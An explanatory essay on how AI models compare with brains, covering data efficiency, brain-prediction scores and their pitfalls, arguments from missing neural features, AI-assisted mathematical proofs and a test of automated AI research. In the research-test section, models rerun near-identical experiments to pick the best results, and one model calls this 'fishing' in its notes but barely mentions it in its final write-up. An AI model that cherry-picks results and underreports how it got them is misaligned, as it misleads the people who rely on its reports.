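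This is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know how quickly a model will pick up a new job. But Hinton gave no measurements, and the comparison doesn't show how much data each learner needed to gain the knowledge it already had. Models seem to become quick learners only after training on a lot of text. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in their input, and cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 30 to 60 times what a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. Yet as Frank notes, even a child who has heard much less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

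### A slow learner can still be good

Good evidence shows that current training methods need more words than a child does to reach a child's command of language. A hundred million words isn't enough for the methods people have tried, and models seem to need billions to learn new tasks from examples. Companies use trillions because they want their models to know much more than language.

Children's ability to learn from less data matters most where data are scarce, as with small languages or physical skills that few people have recorded. Frank also warned that developers might run out of good text. This advantage is much weaker evidence of how capable a model can become where data are plentiful. AlphaGo Zero played millions of practice games, far more than a human learner could, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

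Children's efficiency can also alarm people, because it suggests that far better learning methods exist and that AI could improve suddenly once somebody finds one. Children show that 60 million words can be enough for a learner with a human brain, a body and a family, but not whether engineers can build a machine that learns as well from so little, or how soon.

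## If an AI model predicts brain activity, does it work like a brain?

Neuroscientists can compare the activity inside a model and a brain, which counts of words, watts or connections don't reveal. They show a person or an animal some pictures or sentences, feed the same material to an AI model, and test how well the model's internal activity predicts the brain recordings. The best models predict them well, which has led to many headlines about "brain-like" AI. The method uses real brain data, but its scores are easy to misread.

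### Scoring a model against a neuron

Take one neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the late visual area whose cells respond to objects, and a toy model with only two units, A and B. Experimenters show the monkey a set of pictures, count the neuron's spikes, and run the same pictures through the model. They then look for the weights that best turn the units' outputs into the spike counts. Suppose they find

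spikes = 2 + 10 × A + 4 × B

They keep these weights fixed and try four new pictures.

| New picture | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted spikes | Recorded spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 16 | 12 |

The predictions and the recordings have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring this gives 0.36, so the model explains 36 per cent of the variation in the neuron's responses.

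No model could predict a neuron's recorded responses perfectly, because a neuron doesn't respond identically every time it gets the same picture. Suppose experimenters show the same pictures twice and the two sets of recordings correlate at only 0.64. Even a model that gave the neuron's true average response to every picture would then correlate with either set at only about √0.64, or 0.8. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6, dividing by 0.8 gives 0.75, and squaring that gives 56 per cent of the variation that any model could explain. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses a correction of this kind. A reader who sees only "56 per cent" may not realise that the model failed to explain nearly two thirds of the variation in the recordings.

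Real studies do this for many neurons and much larger models. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models. Its operators fit the weights on 90 per cent of the pictures, test them on the other 10 per cent, and repeat with different splits until every picture has been used for testing. They usually report the layer that predicts best. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that this procedure assumes one layer corresponds to one brain area, although modern networks have far more layers than the visual system has areas.

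Much of the predictive accuracy also comes from the fitted weights. No single unit has to behave like a neuron, as long as some weighted sum of thousands of units does. A high score therefore shows that the model contains much of the information that drives the neurons, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may have arrived at that information quite differently from the brain.

### Where "brain-like AI" came from

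Engineers took the basic plan of convolutional networks from research on the visual cortex, but trained the networks to label pictures, not to imitate neurons. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained this way responded to pictures much as neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recount that a network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This result suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped both the network and the cortex.

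Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did the same for language in 2021, comparing 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the generation before GPT-3, performed best. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) notes that it accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variation in one dataset. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word.

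### Language models and the language network

In November 2025 researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and Georgia Tech presented a more detailed study, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The study compared models with the brain's language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond strongly to language but not to music or arithmetic. The researchers used eight models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested 34 versions of each, saved at different points in training, from the initial random weights to the model after about 300 billion tokens of training.

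Neuroscientists find the language network by looking for brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. The team picked 128 units from each model in the same way. They then fitted linear maps from those units to five sets of brain recordings and tested the maps on stories or topics left out of the fitting.

The match with the brain barely changed over the first 128 million training tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then stayed roughly level. Scores on grammar tests such as BLiMP followed a similar course, while scores on world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. So for most of their training, the models became more capable without becoming more brain-like by this measure. Model size made no reliable difference when every model contributed the same number of units. Earlier comparisons had favoured large models because they provided more units for the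 linear map to use.

To allow for noise, the team divided each correlation by an estimate of how well other people's recordings predict a given person's. A score of 1 means the model predicts a person's recordings about as well as other people's recordings would. The table gives the scores of SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model the team used to check its results on a second model family.

| What people did | Recording method | Score after 250 billion tokens | Score after 4 trillion tokens |
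|---|---|---|---|
| Read short passages | Brain scans (fMRI) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Read sentences word by word | Electrodes on the brain | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Read unconnected six-word sentences | fMRI | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Listened to eight stories | fMRI | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Listened to two other stories | fMRI | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Sixteen times as much training hardly changed the average. The differences between rows are much larger. Someone could use the same model to claim that AI matches the brain perfectly, by citing the top row, or that the two have almost nothing in common, by citing the fifth.

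Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* shared an article that Foom, an AI safety site, published about the study. The article said such findings support interpreting commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like", which would validate both its capabilities and its risks as "the first synthetic braintech". AlKhamissi told Foom that the models' similarity to the brain was "also getting better — probably", but added that researchers were not sure. The paper gives little support for this improvement, because the models' match with the language network levelled off early.

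The language network also doesn't support most of the abilities people admire or fear in AI. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of patients with damage confined to their language areas, who had lost much of their language but could still do mathematics and reason. So even a perfect match with this network would not show that a model reasons like a person. They suggest comparing models with other brain networks as the models acquire knowledge and reasoning.

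### How much can sentence length explain?

Brain scans track blood flow, which changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers shuffle all their sentences before dividing them into a fitting set and a test set, the second sentence of a passage may end up in the test set while the first and third are in the fitting set. The linear map can then predict the scan for the second sentence well just from which passage it came from. Schrimpf's team and several later ones shuffled their data this way.

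Feghhi and colleagues showed how much shuffling mattered by building a model that contained no language. It assigned similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. On shuffled data from people reading short passages, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments. It accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other.

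The researchers then kept each passage together. On this stricter test, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the raw variation in the scans, before any correction for noise. They added simple features one at a time to see how much of that share the features could explain.

| Features included so far | Share of GPT2-XL's score explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
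| A fixed list of numbers for each word's meaning | 81% | 90% |
| Which sense of the word applies | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The second row has much more to do with understanding language than the first. The lists of numbers that represent word meanings are different for "accordion" and "judge", and the brain evidently responds to that difference too. But the lists don't capture word order, so adding them up over a sentence gives the same total for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Sentence length, position and these lists together explained 81 per cent of GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and 90 per cent in the other, so little of the score is left as evidence that the model and the brain combine words in the same way.

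Sentence length and position explained 98 per cent of an untrained GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and all of it in the other. But researchers had taken such models' good scores as a sign that the transformer design is itself somewhat brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept topics apart and still found that untrained models scored about half as well as trained ones. They attributed these scores to how the models combine information across words. Keeping topics apart doesn't rule out an effect of position, though, because sentences on different topics can still come at the same point in a passage.

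In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the work to many more models and methods. They found that word position and the rate at which words arrive predicted the brain recordings they examined about as well as trained language models did. They acknowledge that many studies avoid these pitfalls. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) accepted the criticism of shuffling but said it applied to "a particular thread of papers", not the whole field.

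Some evidence suggests that the match is more than an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations hold under other measures of similarity and are specific to models trained on human language. Position alone should not produce that pattern, because a model can keep track of position whatever it was trained on. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained some models to predict brain recordings badly while trying to preserve their ability to model language. These models did worse on language tasks than the controls, which suggests that the information models share with the brain is useful. The result doesn't show that models and brains process this information alike, since training that removes what brains track in a sentence may remove information that any good language system needs.

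### Better AI, poorer match

If AI models were capable because they process information like brains, more capable models should predict brain activity better. For years, vision models did. On the Brain-Score benchmark, networks that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately also better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, until accuracy reached about 70 per cent and the best networks explained about half the variation. Linsley and colleagues found that beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

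They checked this with hundreds of networks from a public library. About 30 per cent of these recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. The team examined design choices including size, type of network and training data, but none explained why some of the more accurate networks matched the cortex better than others.

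A likely reason is that the most accurate networks use different clues from people. The team ran an online game, ClickMe, in which people marked the parts of a picture that mattered most for recognising the object. As networks became more accurate than people, they relied less on those parts and more on others, such as background textures. When the team trained networks to rely on the same parts as people, the networks matched IT cortex considerably better. Networks can therefore still become better models of the visual system, but improving their accuracy is no longer enough.

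Whether language models become more or less brain-like as they grow depends on the measure, so any such claim has to specify it. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) uses "surprisal", which is high when a model gave the next word a low probability. The larger the model, the worse its surprisal predicted brain scans. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) instead tests whether successive layers of a model match successive moments in the brain's response. By that measure, the match grew with size in the Pythia family, where AlKhamissi and colleagues found no reliable effect of size.

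### Predicting the model from the brain

The usual score doesn't fall when a model uses clues that a brain ignores. For example, a network might have three units, which respond to shape, colour and watermarks, while a monkey's neurons respond only to shape and colour. A linear map from the units to the neurons can give the watermark unit a weight of zero and predict every neuron perfectly, so the network scores 100 per cent. If the neurons are used to predict the units instead, the average score is 67 per cent, because they predict the shape and colour units perfectly but the watermark unit not at all.

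Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, ran this test with recordings from monkeys' IT cortex. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions. The best models explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, but they often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from those responses.

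The mismatch is probably real, at least for IT cortex, and not a result of limited sampling. Electrodes sample only a small part of the cortex, so the recordings might have missed the neurons that match those units. The researchers controlled for this by predicting one monkey's neurons from another's. The results were about equally good in both directions, although the samples were just as limited. Features missing from IT cortex could still exist elsewhere in the brain.

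The units that did match the neurons were also more useful for predicting behaviour. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, found that they predicted how well people and macaques tell objects apart better than the unmatched units did. Some researchers now combine both directions in one score:

combined score = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

A model with a forward score of 50 per cent and a reverse score of 10 per cent would get about 17 per cent, well below the ordinary average of 30 per cent, so a good result in one direction doesn't hide a bad one in the other.

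*Only Brains Align with Brains* compares whole patterns of similarity. Each visual area in one person's brain resembles some areas of another person's brain more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. A good model of an area should have the same pattern, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it. Models that looked equivalent on the usual score differed sharply in how well they matched the pattern.

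### Does prediction explain anything?

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how brains work, and whether explaining brains requires modelling the body too. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on "foundation models" of the brain, which are networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026.

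*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for putting prediction first because models built around easily interpreted features have consistently failed to predict large-scale brain activity. On this view, researchers should get an accurate model and then take it apart to learn how it works, which is much easier to do with a program than with a living brain. Accurate predictions would also help people who use brain-computer interfaces, even before anyone understood how the model made them. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* gives an example of how researchers might learn from an accurate model. Language models tuned on brain recordings can predict the responses of new people to new stories, and researchers can search these models for hypotheses about the auditory cortex.

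Critics object that a model can predict brain activity without explaining it. A barometer, for example, predicts storms, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that researchers find causes only by measuring and manipulating the parts of a system, and that neither Brain-Score nor foundation models can replace such experiments. *Breaking the jar*, also in The Transmitter, holds that the body inescapably shapes what the brain does, so a model of neural recordings alone would leave out part of the explanation.

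The critics are right that predicting brain activity is not enough to explain it, especially when the predictions come from foundation models. Yamins's networks were not trained on neural recordings, so their success gave evidence about what might have shaped the cortex. A foundation model trained on brain recordings is meant to predict them, so its success reveals less. But the supporters also plan to study how the models work internally and test the resulting ideas on brains, and the critics' argument doesn't show that this will fail.

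A harder test is whether a model can be used to control neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used leading vision models to create pictures intended to make monkeys' neurons fire at precise levels. The models had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity, but some did better than others at this new task. This suggests that models can predict brain activity equally well and still differ in how well they capture what drives a neuron.

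### What a score supports in a headline

A high score supports a claim such as "this model's activity predicted about half of the explainable variation in these neurons' responses to these pictures". It does not mean that half of the model's workings are the same as a brain's, and it is no evidence that the model is conscious or will soon match people at other tasks.

A claim can be wrong even when the prediction score behind it is sound. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adrien Doerig and colleagues found that language models can predict how the human brain responds to pictures. Doerig suggests in Stein (2025) that human visual representations "mirror how modern language models represent meaning". However, language models also predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques, which have no language, in a markedly similar pattern. The match is therefore more likely to arise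 because captions and visual cortex both carry information about what is in the picture than because language shapes how people see.

It is also a mistake to assume that a model with a low score must be bad at its task. York University's press release opens by describing a "potential striking flaw" in AI models. The mismatch is a flaw in a model of the monkey's brain, which matters to researchers who use such models to study autism, as Kar's group does, but it is not necessarily a flaw in a machine for recognising objects. Linsley and colleagues think that the unfamiliar strategies of the best networks may be highly valuable for tasks such as analysing medical images. The networks that beat people at ImageNet were not the closest matches to the cortex, as they should have been if a poor match with the brain meant poor ability.

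## Do the differences between AI and brains show what AI cannot do?

Some of the brain's features that AI lacks probably do matter, but a list of differences doesn't show which ones, or for which abilities. People still often take these differences as proof of what AI can't do. They argue, for example, that AI will never think as people do because a brain cell is far more complicated than an artificial unit, or because a child needs far fewer words than a language model to learn language.

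### A bet against the machine

The argument is strongest as a bet. As far as anyone knows, only brains have general intelligence, the ability to learn almost any kind of mental work. Brains have many features that AI lacks, such as spikes, dendrites, chemical signals that reach whole groups of cells, and a body to look after. Nobody knows which of these matter. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being necessary, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is necessary is then

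1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So a critic can reasonably bet against AI without knowing which missing feature will stop it. But the 10 per cent is a guess, and at 1 per cent the result falls to about 0.10. Evidence about particular tasks is much better than either guess, because if a machine without any of the ten features can do a task, none of them is necessary for that task.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that neural networks treat learning as "a sort of statistical modeling". They thought this would never produce the systematic rules behind much human thought, such as those that let anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) also quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why such networks could not explain structured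 thinking or learning from a single example. Yet these critics were defending a theory of the mind as a processor of symbols, which was less like a brain than the networks they attacked.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see truths that no program could reach, and suggested that brains do this through quantum processes that no computer can imitate.

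Claims about consciousness are different, because they could be true without limiting what AI can do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that only brains, and machines with "the same causal powers as brains", can think. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. The person answers every question as well as a native speaker would, but understands none of the answers. More recently the neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. That could also be true of consciousness even if AI could answer every question correctly. However, no theorem or test score can show that a machine is conscious.

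### Flying without feathers

The usual reply is that different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realisability. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used the example of pain. If pain were a certain physical state of a human brain, an octopus could feel it only if its very different brain could be in the same state. Putnam thought it more plausible that pain is whatever plays a certain role, such as making an animal withdraw from injury. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, call a similar idea the "cognition thesis". It holds that cognition can arise in many differently built systems "if they are arranged appropriately". Researchers have looked for cognition in bees, octopuses and slime moulds.

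Aeroplanes are the standard example, since they fly without the feathers, hollow bones and flapping wings of birds. Crows are a less familiar but more relevant example. They make tools and solve unfamiliar problems without a six-layered cortex, using a forebrain with a quite different layout. Anatomists once took the lack of this cortex as a sign that birds lived mostly by instinct.

The reply shows only that a missing feature might not matter. Flapping helps birds land on twigs, which an airliner can't do. The Wright brothers did without feathers, but they badly needed one idea they took from birds. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built a glider whose wings could twist. Someone who had dismissed every difference between birds and gliders as irrelevant would have missed this idea.

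### Name the feature, name the ability

A better approach is to name the missing feature and the ability it is supposed to be necessary for, then check whether anything without the feature has the ability. One clear case refutes the claim. Finding no such case is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a machine may fail for some other reason, such as poor training. The best evidence that a feature matters would come from adding it to a machine, changing nothing else, and seeing the ability appear.

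| Missing feature | Ability that supposedly depends on it | What systems without it do |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layered cortex | Making tools and solving new problems | Crows do both |
| Built-in rules for handling symbols | Structured thinking | Language models write programs and proofs |
| Quantum processes that no computer can imitate | Mathematical insight | AI finds proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades |
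| Synapses that keep changing during use | Getting steadily better at a job | Partial substitutes exist |

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might run a system of symbols internally. If today's models do this, they have the feature that the second row lists as missing, and they acquired it in training without anyone building it in. But then the critics were wrong about what statistical learning could produce.

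People who say AI lacks some ability should name it in advance. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that even sceptics in his field once said they would start to worry when AI solved major mathematical problems. He now complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each new result by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming another thing AI can't do.

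### A brain and a program prove the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

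*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited Claude with solving the Riemann Hypothesis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, objected that Levent Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*). His objection is relevant to the argument from missing features because the partnership included a human brain, which has the features Claude lacks.

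A cleaner case came a month earlier, when OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, implies that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, says that human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The main step was a new equation that the models constructed for the proof.

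As far as anyone outside the companies knows, these models consist of ordinary units without dendrites or spikes. They are probably also much smaller than a brain, although neither company publishes their size. Most of 2026's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations would train about 0.9 trillion parameters, or one for every 180 synapses in the neocortex. A mixture-of-experts model could have several times as many in total, and Alpöge may have used one of the larger models. Still, nothing suggests that either proof needed a brain-sized network.

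Penrose's argument still stands in a narrow sense, because it relied on a theorem about what any fixed set of rules must miss, and no single proof can refute that. But any such limit did not stop programs from solving problems that mathematicians had badly wanted to solve.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede propose that a proof must give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. They have a point about what mathematics is for, and OpenAI called its own manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. But this redefines the achievement after the fact. Writing a proof that people can learn from is a separate ability, and anyone who thinks AI can't write one should say so now and name the feature it lacks.

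### Falling short at research

AI has done much worse at inventing new ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had invented, described in a recent paper that neither model had seen. In the researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

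On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and with equal running times it achieved only 15 per cent. Fable's method achieved no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. In its notes, Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

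The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still couldn't match its results. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out a method that somebody else had already worked out.

This is a real gap, but no particular feature of brains explains it. A critic who said that research needs dendrites and mathematics doesn't would have to give a reason. A simpler explanation is that research is harder to check. Lean can check a model's proof within minutes or hours, while a training experiment is slow and expensive and gives noisy results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related point that agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify.

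Epoch AI also set a high standard by comparing the models with a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have come up with anything as good. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so the result describes models in late 2026, not a permanent limit.

### Learning on the job

Of the differences between AI and brains, AI's lack of learning after deployment is among the most likely to matter. A person's synapses change every working day, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Continued learning is how a new employee who starts out slow can become an expert in the firm's odd habits after a year.

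Henry Molaison lost part of this ability in 1953, when surgeons removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could still reason and hold a conversation, and he scored above average on an intelligence test. But he forgot new people and events within minutes, so he could not have learned the names of his colleagues or the history of a project. He did get better at some physical skills with practice, though he didn't remember practising. The comparison with a language model is loose, but it suggests that a mind can be intelligent from moment to moment and still be unable to build up knowledge of a job.

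A model can keep new information in its input instead. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so a model that accepts a million tokens at once could hold about four days of a person's thinking. A model can also write notes for later, as Molaison could. These substitutes can be very effective. Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, describes a system called ELITE that keeps improvements to its own tools and procedures from one task to the next. ELITE raised its score on a software repair test from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent without changing the underlying model.

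Engineers have also begun to add the missing feature, learning during use. The survey describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and improved by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It kept improving for eight rounds, but the same method either didn't help smaller models or made them worse. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 TTT-Discover, which continues to train a model while it works on a problem, produced code for a graphics chip that ran over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The model was learning only for that one problem, so the result doesn't show that a model can accumulate skill over a year of varied work.

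To test this directly, researchers could give two copies of a model the same job for several months, letting both keep notes but only one update its weights. If the copy with fixed weights fell steadily behind, updating weights would matter for that job, but if it kept up, notes would be enough.

### Are people next-word predictors too?

Some people make the opposite mistake. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because, they argued, the models string words together by probability without regard to meaning. The next year, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". When Aaronson used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), readers who missed the joke scolded him for belittling the models.

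Altman was presumably joking too, but some people hold the view seriously. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) names the view in its title and defines it as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". People notice that the models talk like humans and infer that humans must think like the models. Words such as "prompt" and "training data" then give them a ready way to describe themselves.

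Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but similar output doesn't prove a similar mechanism. Different mechanisms can do the same task, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A machine's success at a task is therefore no evidence that it works like a brain, or that brains work like it. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, for example, but only aeroplanes use engines. If thinking is only choosing the next word, it is also hard to explain how the patients who lost much of their language could still do mathematics.

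Language models produce one token at a time, but their later training rewards them for solving problems, so "next-word predictor" is an incomplete description. Novelists also write one word at a time, and knowing this reveals little about how a novelist or a model chooses the words.

Capraro worries that employers who see workers as producers of text will find them easier to replace, and that doctors may trust a fluent patient's words over visible signs of illness. He presents these as hypotheses, since nobody has yet measured how common the belief is or what effects it has. He also says the models are better at producing well-formed text than at using language in the world. That may be true of particular tasks, but the evidence has to come from those tasks, not from the models' lack of a body or emotions.

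### Comparing how they learn

Rothschild proposes comparing how people and machines learn in general, rather than comparing their parts. He argues that most modern AI learns in one way, by gradually correcting its errors against a target. The target doesn't have to come from a teacher; for a language model, it is the next word in the text.

A program that learns chess by playing can even make its own targets. Suppose it rates a position at 0.5, an even chance of winning, and a move later rates the new position at 0.7. It treats the later rating as the better one and moves the earlier rating a tenth of the way towards it:

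0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52

Over millions of positions, information about wins and losses spreads back to the early moves. In 1972, psychologists proposed a very similar rule to explain how animals learn that a bell means food. Dopamine signals in mammals' brains closely track this kind of error. This resemblance is more useful than a similar number of connections, because researchers can use it to predict what an animal or a machine will learn from a given experience.

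Richard Sutton, a pioneer of this way of learning from rewards, doubts that animals learn from labelled answers, and points out that "squirrels don't go to school". Rothschild agrees that animals aren't given labels in nature but suggests that brains may construct their own targets, as the chess program does.

The proposal has limits, which Rothschild mostly acknowledges. Almost any learning fits a vague enough version of the description, so the comparison is informative only where the error signal is precise enough to drive learning. AI's success shows that gradually correcting errors can produce sophisticated abilities, but not that it produced ours. The network's design also matters, and Rothschild says deep networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations of moving objects. Two learners can also use the same learning rule but need very different amounts of data.

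Researchers still have to test a learner to find out what it can do, and Voudouris and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from research on animals. Psychologists once concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. They had put a treat in a container, moved it behind a screen, left the treat there and shown the dog the empty container. The dogs searched badly, but later work found that the container had distracted them, and dogs did better on other tests. Language models have had similar trouble with sums such as 100100100 + 999999, because they receive numbers in chunks instead of one digit at a time. When researchers reduced that problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

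The opposite risk is familiar from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans was responding to tiny movements that people made without realising it, and he failed when nobody in view knew the answer. Similarly, some image classifiers lose accuracy when researchers alter a picture in ways that people can't see, which suggests that the classifiers relied on superficial patterns.

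Epoch AI's test of AI research guarded against both mistakes. The researchers chose a paper that the first two models had not seen and kept them offline, so that a remembered method wouldn't be mistaken for an invention. In a separate experiment, they gave Fable 5 the paper's text to find out whether it could carry out the method even if it couldn't invent it.
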